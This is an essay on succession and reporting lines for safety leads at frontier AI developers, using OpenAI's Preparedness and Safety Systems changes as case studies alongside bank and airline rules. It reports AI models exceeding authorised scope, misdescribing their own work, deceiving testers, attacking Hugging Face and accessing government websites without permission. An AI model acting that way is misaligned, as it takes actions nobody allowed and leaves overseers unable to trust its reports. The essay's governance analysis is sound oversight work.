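| Unresolved disagreements | The head of product thinks our chemistry filter blocks too many honest users. I think he is half right. |

The list of promises may be the hardest to write, because staff often don't know what the company has promised. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were kept in separate compartments: "I could never really tell what we had promised". If a safety lead has the same trouble, she should at least say so in the file she leaves her successor.

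Most entries in the table contain an opinion, and a successor would miss those opinions more than the facts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, takes a similar view of handovers between their senior managers. According to its *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*, the material should include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures" and an assessment of what to deal with first.

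A leader who leaves the whole handover file until her last week will forget things, and if she falls seriously ill before then, she won't write it. TISA's *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will* (2019), guidance from a British industry association, reports that financial firms most commonly require each senior manager to keep a "living will", a document the manager updates often to record how ongoing issues stand. A safety lead could update hers after every release, while she still remembers the close decisions.

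The company's lawyers may dislike this file, because someone suing the company could obtain it, and a sentence such as "I would not renew this" would look terrible if the company had renewed the exception. The worry is reasonable, and it will push leaders towards bland entries. But the same sentence would help a successor decide whether to renew the exception, and the company can't get that help without accepting the legal risk. It can at least stop anyone from softening the file later by giving a copy to the board's secretary on the day the leader signs it. It also has to restrict who can read the file, which will describe weaknesses that an attacker could use.

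### How many releases an interim holder decides

Suppose a developer releases a major model every six weeks, starting at the end of week 6. Its safety lead resigns at the start of week 1 and leaves two weeks later. A permanent successor takes over 26 weeks after the resignation. An interim lead therefore runs the safety work for 24 weeks and decides on four releases, at the end of weeks 6, 12, 18 and 24.

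| What changes | Weeks under an interim holder | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 4 |
| The leader stays for eight weeks | 18 | 3 |
| The company keeps a list of candidates and needs only 14 weeks | 12 | 2 |
| The leader stays for eight weeks and the company needs only 14 | 6 | 1 |
| The deputy becomes the permanent holder when the leader goes | 0 | 0 |

Each extra six weeks of notice means one fewer release while the post is vacant. But few people will stay that long once they have decided to leave, and a leader on bad terms with her colleagues may do little good by staying. The search is easier to shorten because the company controls when it starts. A chief executive who waits for a resignation before considering candidates makes the vacancy longer than it needs to be.

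If the deputy only fills in while the company looks for someone else, the company still goes 24 weeks and four releases without a permanent successor. She will make those four release decisions better than someone who has never made one, so her practice matters even if she will never get the job.

The table slightly favors outside candidates because it assumes that a new leader is fully effective on her first day. If she needs six weeks to understand the company's tests, a fifth release goes out before she can judge a close case. The pace of releases matters just as much. If the company released every three weeks, the interim holder in the original example would decide on eight releases.

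### Inside and outside successors

An inside successor can start sooner because she knows the reasons for earlier decisions and which executives need persuading. But she may have helped make the mistakes the handover file should disclose, and she will have to delay some old friends' launches. An outsider has fewer loyalties and may notice risks that everyone else has got used to, but she has to build her standing from nothing. If she comes from a competitor, she also can't use its confidential methods.

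The best-known research on interim chief executives suggests that companies should try to avoid a gap between permanent ones. Gary Ballinger and Jeremy Marcel (2010), in *The Use of an Interim CEO during Succession Episodes and Firm Performance*, compared successions at American listed companies with and without an interim chief executive. The companies that used one performed worse and had a higher long-term risk of failure.

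This evidence is weaker for AI companies than it looks. A board is more likely to need an interim chief executive when the last one left in a crisis, so researchers can't fully separate the effect of the interim from the effect of the crisis. Financial performance is also a poor measure of safety, since a safety lead who delayed a dangerous model would hurt the company's results for a while. But a temporary safety lead, like an interim chief executive, would probably find it hard to start anything that takes longer than her expected tenure, such as a new series of tests.

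A trained deputy is usually a better successor than an outsider, mainly because she can take over without a gap between leaders. An outsider makes more sense when the safety work has failed and the deputy was involved.

### OpenAI's Head of Preparedness

OpenAI has put a founding leader, internal stand-ins and a recruit from a rival in its Head of Preparedness post, and has also left it vacant. The company announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 (Das, 2023, *AI's DEFCON Team*), and named Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, as its leader in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. The team was to track catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons, and to write the policy that became the *Preparedness Framework*. That December, Mądry told US senators that his team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*).

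Mądry led the team for about nine months. In July 2024, less than a week before a group of senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety, OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* describes this as a removal, though OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work. OpenAI did not announce the move at the time. Altman confirmed it on 23 July, after the press had reported it, and said that executives Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over the team in the meantime, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). Robson (2024), in *OpenAI safety leader switches duties to work on “very important research project”*, understood the arrangement to be temporary, but Mądry is not publicly known to have returned to the post.

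In losing him, the team may have lost influence as well as a leader. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point he was the only person in a safety role at the company "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, and Weng might well have disagreed. If it is even partly right, the two stand-ins who took over his duties did not have the influence he had.

Neither of them stayed long. Weng left the company in November 2024. Candela, who had become Head of Preparedness, gave up the post in late March 2025 to become an intern on a team working on healthcare, and announced this on LinkedIn about three weeks later. By July he was head of recruiting, according to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025). Because he was still at the company, a successor could have asked him about his old job, but OpenAI did not appoint one.

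OpenAI presented this as a reorganisation. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that all governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. The chair changes every year, which the spokesperson said was meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

A committee that changes its chair every year gets regular practice at handovers, and no single resignation is likely to seriously disrupt its work. But each chair has only a year to build up standing with the executives, and must leave at about the point when she has it. A two-year term, with a chair-elect serving beside the chair, would keep most of that practice and give each chair longer to build and use her standing.

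The group's chair was also less visible to the public than a head of preparedness, and somebody had to answer for decisions in public. On 14 April 2025, about three weeks after Candela stepped down, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The company said the model didn't need a separate report because it was not a frontier model. That may have been correct, but outsiders could not tell who had decided this.

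Nobody is publicly known to have been Head of Preparedness during the next ten months. OpenAI advertised the post on 18 December 2025, almost nine months after Candela left it. Altman promoted it himself and warned applicants that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). On 3 February 2026 he announced that Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic's technical staff, had got the job. The listing had offered base pay of up to $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

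OpenAI filled the post less than seven weeks after advertising it. If it had begun when Candela stepped down and moved at the same speed, it would have had a new head by mid-May 2025. It may have searched quietly before December, or it may have believed for most of the year that it didn't need a head and then changed its mind. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* quotes Altman describing Scandinaro as "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere", which hardly suggests that he thought the post unimportant. At one release every six weeks, a gap of about 45 weeks would cover seven or eight releases.

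Scandinaro's broad role seems to have lasted about six months. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and handed its subject areas to senior staff on other teams. Press reports said Scandinaro would now focus on AI that improves itself. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, the interim head of safety systems.

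Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both accounts say the work was divided by subject. They disagree about whether what remains is still a team. For a handover, whether the group is called a team matters less than whether someone still compares results across subjects. A model might fall just below the threshold in both biology and cyber, for example, and each specialist could reasonably approve it without knowing about the other result. Jain may be making that comparison, since all three leaders report to her. Until its denial, OpenAI had not said publicly that the work reported to her.

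Agarwal also left the company in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Because terms on the advisory group last one year, someone else may already have been chairing it. Still, within one month OpenAI lost its head of safety systems and the person who had run its safety governance, and its Head of Preparedness apparently changed jobs, so a plan that relied on one of them to cover for another would have failed.

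### Handovers at British financial firms

Some other industries have legally binding handover rules. The closest model is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named people at financial firms answerable for particular duties. The FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime* applies the regime's handover rules to banks, most large insurers and the "enhanced" class of other financial firms.

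Under FCA rules, a firm must take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager and that manager's bosses, by the manager's first day in the job, all the information the manager could reasonably expect to need. The firm must have a written policy on how it does this and keep records of the steps it took. Guidance attached to the rule adds that the material should cover possible rule breaches and any unresolved concerns a regulator has raised. The firm should also take reasonable steps to get the predecessor's contribution, perhaps as a signed handover certificate, though the FCA accepts that this will sometimes be impractical.

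A frontier developer could copy nearly all of this now, but it would need to list what the handover must contain. Banks and their regulators have had years to settle what a finance director needs to know, so "all information" has a fairly clear meaning for them. Nobody has settled that for a safety lead, whose job differs from one company to the next.

Britain recently loosened its rules on temporary cover. Roberts, a law firm partner, explains in *Time's Up* that a firm could previously let someone without regulatory approval fill a senior post for less than 12 weeks if the absence was temporary or reasonably unforeseen. Since 24 April 2026, the firm has had 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the candidate can stay in the role until the regulator decides. According to the FCA (2026), the conduct rules for senior managers apply to the candidate in the meantime.

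The regulator's legal deadline for that decision is three months. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposes to cut it to two months, which the regulators already use as a voluntary target. A stand-in could therefore serve for about 21 weeks if the regulator meets its target, and about 25 if it takes the full three months. The imaginary developer's 24 weeks would fit only within the longer period. A limit that is tolerable for banks would be too generous for a company that changes its basic product every six weeks, which banks rarely do.

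Under the old limit, a firm that couldn't finish in time had to leave the post without a lawful holder or push through a candidate it was unsure about. A developer might do better with a softer rule that requires the board itself to approve each major release after eight weeks under an interim holder. This would give the chief executive a strong reason to fill the post quickly without forcing a bad appointment.

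AI companies can't reproduce the regulator's role in the British system by themselves. The FCA and the Bank of England approve people for senior posts and can punish them afterwards. No government appears to do this for the safety leads of AI developers, and a regulator would first have to decide what makes someone fit for the job.

### Notice of a vacancy at an American airline

American airlines must notify their local Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) office within ten days if their head of safety changes or the post falls vacant. The rule is in *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. It also requires each airline to have a qualified person serving full-time as Director of Safety, or in an equivalent post, and to state that person's name, duties and authority in its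 manual.

The regulation sets no limit on how long the post may stay empty. In 2012 the FAA advised its inspectors, in *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69*, that a vacancy should last only as long as the airline reasonably needed, which in practice then meant 10 to 60 days. The airline could appoint a qualified employee, ask the FAA to accept someone with comparable experience, or try to show that it could operate just as safely without the post. The notice expired in 2013, so the 60-day figure describes past practice and isn't binding now, but OpenAI's vacancy of about ten months was roughly five times as long as that.

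The ten-day notice would suit AI companies very well. It takes almost no effort, and it gives the regulator a reason to ask who is making the decisions. The requirement to serve full-time would be a bigger change. At OpenAI in 2024, Weng took on the Preparedness team while already running other safety work, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers have held the post alongside other senior jobs. Combining the post with another job may be worthwhile when the holder is a founder with great influence, but a stand-in with two jobs is likely to neglect the unfamiliar one.

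Airlines obey the notice rule because they can't fly without a certificate from the FAA. An American AI developer needs no comparable licence to release a model, so a legislature that copied the rule would have to attach a fine to it. The FAA can also check a candidate against a list of required licences and experience. AI safety has no equivalent of a pilot's licence, and creating one too early might keep out some of the best people, since the field is young and many of them came from other fields.

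### What a listed AI company would have to disclose

A developer that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose some departures to investors. Listed companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Item 5.02 of the form covers changes among directors and senior officers. For officers, that period generally starts when the person gives notice, so investors may learn of the departure before the officer's last day. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing to list and might do so in 2027.

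Item 5.02 would probably not cover the company's safety lead. It applies to departing directors, the president, the principal executive, financial, accounting and operating officers, and anyone who performs similar functions. It also applies to "named executive officers", which in practice mostly adds the three best-paid executives besides the chief executive and the finance chief. To be covered, a safety lead would therefore have to be both an executive officer, roughly someone who makes policy for the whole company, and one of its highest earners. Base pay of $555,000 is unlikely to put anyone among the highest earners at a company of OpenAI's size, though share awards could.

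If Anthropic were listed, it would have to report on the form the departure of a Responsible Scaling Officer who was also a director or one of its best-paid executives. It would not have to report the departure of a less well-paid successor, even if the successor had exactly the same power to refuse a release. The requirement depends on pay and rank because Congress and the commission designed these disclosures for investors, who want to know who runs the business and how much those people are paid.

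When a covered officer leaves, the company must report the departure and its date, but it generally needn't explain why. The rule is stricter for directors. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must describe it and file any letter the director has written about it.

That provision for directors would be the most useful one to extend to safety leads. The commission could expand Item 5.02 to cover any officer who must approve releases under the company's published safety framework. A company might respond by removing the approval requirement from its framework, so the commission would also need to cover whoever runs the framework's tests. Until then, a listed developer can voluntarily report a safety lead's departure on the same form and by the same deadline.

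## Choosing whom the safety lead reports to

A safety lead's reporting line is the chain of managers who direct her, assess her and can remove her. Even if she has the power to delay a release, she may hesitate to use it against the person who sets her pay. A company that trains a good deputy and keeps an honest handover file can still waste much of that work by putting the new safety lead under an executive whose success depends on launching the next model quickly.

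### Four possible lines

Suppose a model in training begins to hide some of its actions from its testers. The safety lead wants to delay the launch by three weeks to fix this. Whether she gets the delay depends partly on whom she reports to.

| Who manages the safety lead | When she probably hears of the problem | Who can overrule her | What happens when she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head of research | Within a day or two | The head of research, who also has to finish the model | The head of research chooses her successor and can shrink the job |
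| The chief executive | When it reaches senior management | The chief executive | The chief executive chooses her successor, and may put that person under someone else |
| The general counsel | At the formal review before launch | The general counsel or the chief executive | The general counsel chooses, and may prefer another lawyer |
| An executive for daily work, and a board committee for appointment, pay and removal | Within a day or two, if the executive is the head of research | The executive, though she can take the dispute to the committee | The committee chooses, and nobody can change the line without its consent |

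A safety lead in the research department has the best information, since she works beside the people who first notice that something is wrong. But her manager has to weigh her advice against his own deadline. If he decides against her, the people above him may never learn that they disagreed.

Reporting to the chief executive gives the safety lead a higher rank and takes her disputes to someone who also has to think about regulators, lawsuits and the company's reputation. But chief executives are busy, and she might get half an hour a week. She would need her own staff in the training teams to find out what to raise in that time. The arrangement also depends heavily on the chief executive's interest in safety, so it could easily lapse when a new one takes over.

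The safety lead could report to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, who isn't responsible for launching models and is used to telling colleagues that they can't do something. But lawyers protect the company from liability, which only partly overlaps with protecting the public from harm. They might pay little attention to a danger that no law covers. They may also press the safety lead to keep a blander handover file. The safety lead could instead report to a head of security, who would understand the technical work better.

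In the fourth arrangement, an executive manages the safety lead's daily work, but directors decide whether to appoint or remove her. Internal auditors, who check a company's controls, commonly work this way. An executive approves their expenses and provides office space, while the board decides whether to appoint or remove the chief auditor. The US Federal Reserve similarly requires chief risk officers at large bank holding companies to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

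The double reporting line also has drawbacks. Directors work part-time and will judge the safety lead largely by what executives tell them about her. Some colleagues will tell her less if they think she will pass it on to the board. But the double line is the only one of the four arrangements in which the executives who want to launch can't replace her by themselves.

### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

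OpenAI put its safety teams under its research department. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been a vice president of research and the head of alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals people intend, and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, would report to her as Johannes Heidecke's interim replacement.

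Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Glaese's post was new and that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke. Stan also wrote that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

The rest of the reporting line is less certain. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter piece by aidatumpoint. That is plausible, since Chen announced the change and Glaese's job is in research, but the main press accounts don't mention it or identify Heidecke's manager before the reorganisation. If he reported straight to Chen, the company added a layer between its head of safety systems and its research chief. If he reported to someone else, Chen may have gained new authority over safety. The difference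 matters a good deal, and OpenAI could easily clear it up.

Some early coverage also confused two departures. On 9 July, the day before Zeff's article appeared, Chang's *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that a senior safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July. That executive was Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist. He had announced the date himself on 8 July, according to *OpenAI再失一名元老* by the Taiwanese journalist 莊, and said he had no particular reason for leaving. Heidecke's last day is not publicly known. aidatumpoint puts it at the end of July, and Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) also gives July.

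By late September, press reports were calling Jain "head of safety systems", without the word "interim". OpenAI may have given her the job permanently, or reporters may have shortened her title. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes Robinson, who left OpenAI in late September, as the leader of Safety Systems since 2024. But Heidecke held that post for most of the period, so Robinson probably led a team within the organisation. He worked on system cards, which OpenAI publishes to describe a model's tests and risks.

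### The case for integration

Chen told Zeff that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". This argument is stronger than critics of the reorganisation tend to acknowledge.

Researchers settle much of a model's behaviour while they train it. If they reward a model only for finishing tasks, it may learn to ignore limits that get in the way. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which lets staff look for signs of deception, but some training methods make that reasoning harder to read. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can ask for filters and monitoring, but retraining it would be expensive. A safety lead who joins the discussion before training starts may prevent a problem that a reviewer with more authority would only discover later.

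Faster releases make this more pressing. A separate three-week review takes up a quarter of a twelve-week release cycle but half of a six-week one. As the cycle shortens, a company that leaves its safety work to the end has to cut the review or delay every launch, and executives will not tolerate the delays for long. Testing throughout training avoids some of this conflict because staff have fewer surprises to deal with in the last week.

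In the memo, Chen also mentioned "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". When safety and research are separate departments, they compete for the same chips and engineers, and a dispute over two days of computing time may have to go to the chief executive. A shared manager could settle it in an hour. Perhaps more importantly, a research leader who is also responsible for safety can't blame another department when a model misbehaves.

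Glaese's background also supports the argument. OpenAI put the safety teams under someone who had led alignment research and presumably understood their work better than most executives would.

Gizmodo also offered a generous explanation, that the industry is immature and the points at which a company needs safety checks keep changing. It found no direct evidence for the less generous explanation, that OpenAI was cutting its safety procedures to release products faster.

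### The case for independence

aidatumpoint argued that the number of safety leaders who had left OpenAI mattered less than the structure they left behind. The concern is that one executive benefits from fast training and also decides how seriously to take a warning about it. He doesn't need to act in bad faith for this to go wrong. He will hear every day from people who have worked for months on the model and think it is ready. The safety lead's doubts will reach him less often, and may rest on a test result that nobody fully understands.

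The chief executive and the board may also never learn of the disagreement. If the research leader settles it within his department, they receive an agreed recommendation and have no reason to ask whether anyone objected. The engineers who could repeat the disputed test depend on the same department for their promotions, which gives them some reason not to pursue the matter.

Chen's point about accountability holds only if the company punishes safety failures as reliably as it rewards launches, which it probably can't do. Everyone sees within days whether a launch has succeeded, but a safety failure may take a year to appear, or may never appear because the company was lucky. Even a conscientious executive responsible for both will tend to hear much more about the launches.

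Supporters of integration can answer that an independent safety lead often knows too little about the research. Even a senior safety lead may learn about each model from a slide presentation if they work outside the research department. Researchers mention small worries to colleagues who sit nearby long before they would report them to another department.

The safety lead needs early access to research, but a company can give her that without giving her manager control over her job. She could place her own staff in each training team and see test results as soon as the researchers do, while a board committee decides on her pay and removal. Financial auditors similarly read a company's accounts without working for its finance chief. She would still miss some of the researchers' informal conversation. That loss seems worth accepting for the person who judges whether a model is safe to release,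 though not for every engineer who works on safeguards.

Glaese's experience only partly addresses the problem, because the next vice president of research and safety might have spent a whole career making models more capable and would have the same authority over the safety teams.

A company can find out which side's worry applies to it by reviewing its last ten releases and noting, for each serious problem, when the safety team first learned of it and what happened next. If the team usually learned too late, the company should move it closer to research, but that will not help if the team knew in time and someone overruled it. OpenAI has not published such a record, so outsiders can't tell how far Chen's diagnosis fits its past releases.

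### Training pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI soon had to make difficult decisions under its new arrangement. After the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August, Axios reported. The pause covered reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for release, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

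According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it had the right tools and access. The model was rated Critical for this reason, but OpenAI still released it, with stronger safeguards.

On 28 September, however, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking with them.

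Jain gave the public explanation. She said the model was better than earlier ones in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

These events show that OpenAI could still stop a release after it had moved safety into research. They are much weaker evidence that the new reporting line caused the decision, or even made it more likely.

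Jain explained the decision, but it is not publicly known who made it. She may have persuaded reluctant research leaders to wait. They may equally have agreed at once, or reached the same conclusion before she did.

OpenAI was also still under pressure over the Hugging Face attack. On the day it confirmed the decision, it apologised for its poor handling of an incident in which its models had accessed Australian government websites without permission. The same day, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, published a study showing that GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks far more often than two earlier models. Earlier that month, Altman had joined a call for slower AI development. A company in that position would probably have been cautious whoever its safety lead reported to.

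The decision is hard to compare with the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched in the week that Heidecke told staff he was leaving. Zeff reported that the company had acknowledged concerning forms of misaligned behaviour in that model too, and it released it anyway. The attack on Hugging Face became public between the two decisions, and outsiders don't know whether GPT-5.6's faults were nearly as bad as the later model's.

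The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have bothered customers. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a bad product, so a head of research has commercial reasons to hold it back. A better test of the reporting line would be a model that does exactly what its users ask and is very good at helping a malicious user design a virus, because the safety lead's interests would then overlap much less with those of the people who want to launch.

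### The three lines model

Much of the quarrel over integration comes from treating safety as one job. Banks and many other large companies divide the work of managing risk using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised in 2020. At an AI developer the division might look like this:

- The teams that train and launch models manage the risks they create. They would notice that a model hides its actions, and change its training.
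- A separate risk office sets the standards and challenges those teams. It would decide whether the new training had really solved the problem.
- Internal auditors check everyone else's work and report to the board. They might pick three past releases and find out whether the risk office followed its own rules.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could reveal risks that no team was covering, make the company's existing practices work better and help the board oversee management.

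*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) makes the case for the auditors in more detail. They would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett also acknowledges that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise a bad safety practice. The last problem seems the most serious for now, because few people have both an auditor's training and enough knowledge of frontier models.

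On this view, OpenAI's July reorganisation was partly sensible. The Safety Systems engineers who build safeguards benefit from working closely with the people who train the models, so they could reasonably stay under Glaese. But the person who judges whether those safeguards are good enough should report to someone outside research. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes some of these judgments, but it can only advise.

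Dividing the work this way has its own problems. Researchers may become careless if they think that catching mistakes is the risk office's job. The two groups will also repeat some of each other's tests, which is a problem when computing power is scarce. And many banks used some version of the three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, so the model doesn't prevent disasters by itself.

### Evidence from banks

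Nobody appears to have compared AI developers with different reporting lines, and there are so few companies that it would be hard to learn much from a comparison. Studies of banks are the closest substitute. Many banks have a chief risk officer, a senior executive who watches for dangers such as bad loans and has to restrain colleagues with more to gain from taking risks.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 American banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. They measured each bank's share returns and its return on equity, the profit it made on shareholders' money. Their regressions allowed for other features of the bank, such as the size and independence of its board and how many shares the chief executive owned. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board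 did significantly better, or at least less badly, than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or to someone else. The usual measures of good governance mostly made no difference, and some were associated with worse results.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013) examines the risk officer's standing at 72 large, listed American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher on the study's index if, for example, its risk officer was among its five best-paid executives, earned more relative to the chief executive, or dealt with a risk committee that had relevant experience. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses, measured from their worst days on the stock market. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme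 losses in the next.

Together the studies suggest that a company should give its safety lead both a reporting line to the board and high standing among executives, but the evidence is weak. Banks choose their own arrangements, and a cautious board might well both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Statistical controls remove only part of this problem. Aebi and colleagues also studied a single crisis, so their result might partly reflect how that crisis unfolded.

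A larger problem is that share returns measure how the bank's owners fared. When a bank makes bad loans, its shareholders lose money, so directors who care only about shareholders still have good reason to listen to the risk officer. If an AI model helps someone carry out an attack, most of the harm falls on strangers. A reporting line to the board will protect those strangers only if the directors take their interests seriously, as directors of public benefit corporations are supposed to do.

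Bank risk officers also have decades of data on loans and losses. An AI safety lead often must argue from a handful of tests that experts interpret differently, so directors will find it harder to back her against a confident head of research. She may therefore need more formal protection than a bank's risk officer.

### Protecting the safety lead from removal

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards for banks, has written rules for exactly this kind of protection. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) covers the whole of the risk officer's employment:

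- The board or its risk committee approves the officer's appointment, dismissal and any other change to the post. It also reviews the officer's performance and approves the pay and budget.
- If the bank removes the officer, it says so publicly and discusses the reasons with its regulator.
- The officer has direct access to the board or the risk committee, and can meet them without executive directors in the room.
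- The officer has no responsibility for any part of the business that earns revenue, and in principle holds no other senior job.

The principles are not law by themselves. National regulators decide how to apply them, so their force varies from one country to another.

A frontier developer could adopt nearly all of this without waiting for a regulator. The ban on a second job, like the airlines' full-time rule, would be the largest change. The phrase about "other changes" may be the most useful part, because a company can easily sideline a safety lead without dismissing her. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from Preparedness to other research in 2024 without announcing it. In July 2026 it put its head of safety systems under a vice president with a new title. Under a rule like Basel's, directors would have had to approve both moves. The directors might have agreed without much argument, but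 executives would first have had to explain the moves, and the directors could have asked the person affected.

A developer's version might read: "The safety committee appoints the Head of Safety and sets her pay and budget. Only the committee may dismiss her, change her duties or change whom she reports to, and it must first hear from her in private. The same rules protect anyone who fills the post temporarily. The company announces any removal within five working days." Without the sentence about temporary holders, a chief executive could avoid the rules by never making a permanent appointment.

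This protection would not cover the safety lead's staff, and dismissals at OpenAI show how much that can matter. At the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They then wrote an open letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies, asking OpenAI to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

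Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he received nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

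OpenAI denied this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

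Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argued that the dismissals would make other employees more reluctant to speak, whatever the truth was. That seems likely, because an employee who can't find out what her colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

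One of Korbak's fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, has not come true so far. In November the company included METR among the first outside organisations to carry out assessments from within OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This counts in OpenAI's favour, though it does little to explain why the company dismissed the three researchers.

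If Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, the head of safety delivered the company's decision to him, so a rule that made her harder to dismiss would not have protected him. The board committee could instead review any decision to dismiss a senior safety researcher, or anyone whose job includes dealing with outside evaluators, before it takes effect. The company would give the committee its evidence in writing, and the employee could respond. The review could stay confidential, which would respect OpenAI's wish to keep employment matters private. In an urgent case, such as a suspected theft of a model, the company could suspend the person's access at once and hold the review within a week.

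Such rules will sometimes protect someone who should be removed. A safety lead may be incompetent, or may block releases out of excessive caution, and her manager must then spend time convincing directors who know less about her work than he does. The committee can limit the damage by reviewing her performance every year and asking researchers and outside testers about it, so that it learns of problems before an executive wants to remove her.

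## Equipping the board to oversee safety through a change of leadership

Giving directors the final say over a safety lead's job helps only if they know what is happening inside the company. When she leaves, they lose one of their best sources just as they need to find out whether the safety work has suffered.

### What a safety committee needs

Boards usually hand detailed oversight to a small committee of directors. A safety committee first needs a written mandate that sets out what it oversees, which decisions need its approval and what it can do if it disagrees. If the mandate covers only releases, the directors may have no clear right to ask about a dangerous model that the company uses internally. They should also be able to order the company to hire replacements if the safety team loses half its engineers, because halting a release would do little to help the team. The mandate should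 include the committee's say in appointing and removing the safety lead, or a new chief executive could quietly take that say away.

Committee members need to speak to safety staff without an executive in the room. These meetings should be routine, because if the chair talks to two researchers every month, nobody will assume they have complained about their manager.

The committee also needs technical advisers who work only for it and read test results before executives summarise them. Two advisers would cost about $1.1 million a year in base pay if each earned the $555,000 that OpenAI offered its Head of Preparedness. The committee should hire them itself, because advisers on loan from the research department will eventually want to go back.

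No executive should sit on the committee. Directors whose own businesses buy from or sell to the developer should preferably stay off the committee too, although people who know enough about AI to be useful often have such ties.

Finally, the company has to tell the committee about incidents promptly. A rule to report "serious" incidents is weak because the people who decide what is serious are often the ones who made the mistake. A better rule would name events that anyone can recognise. For example, the company might have to notify the chair within 24 hours whenever a model reaches a system that nobody authorised it to use, even if it does no damage. Directors would receive some trivial reports, which their advisers could sort through.

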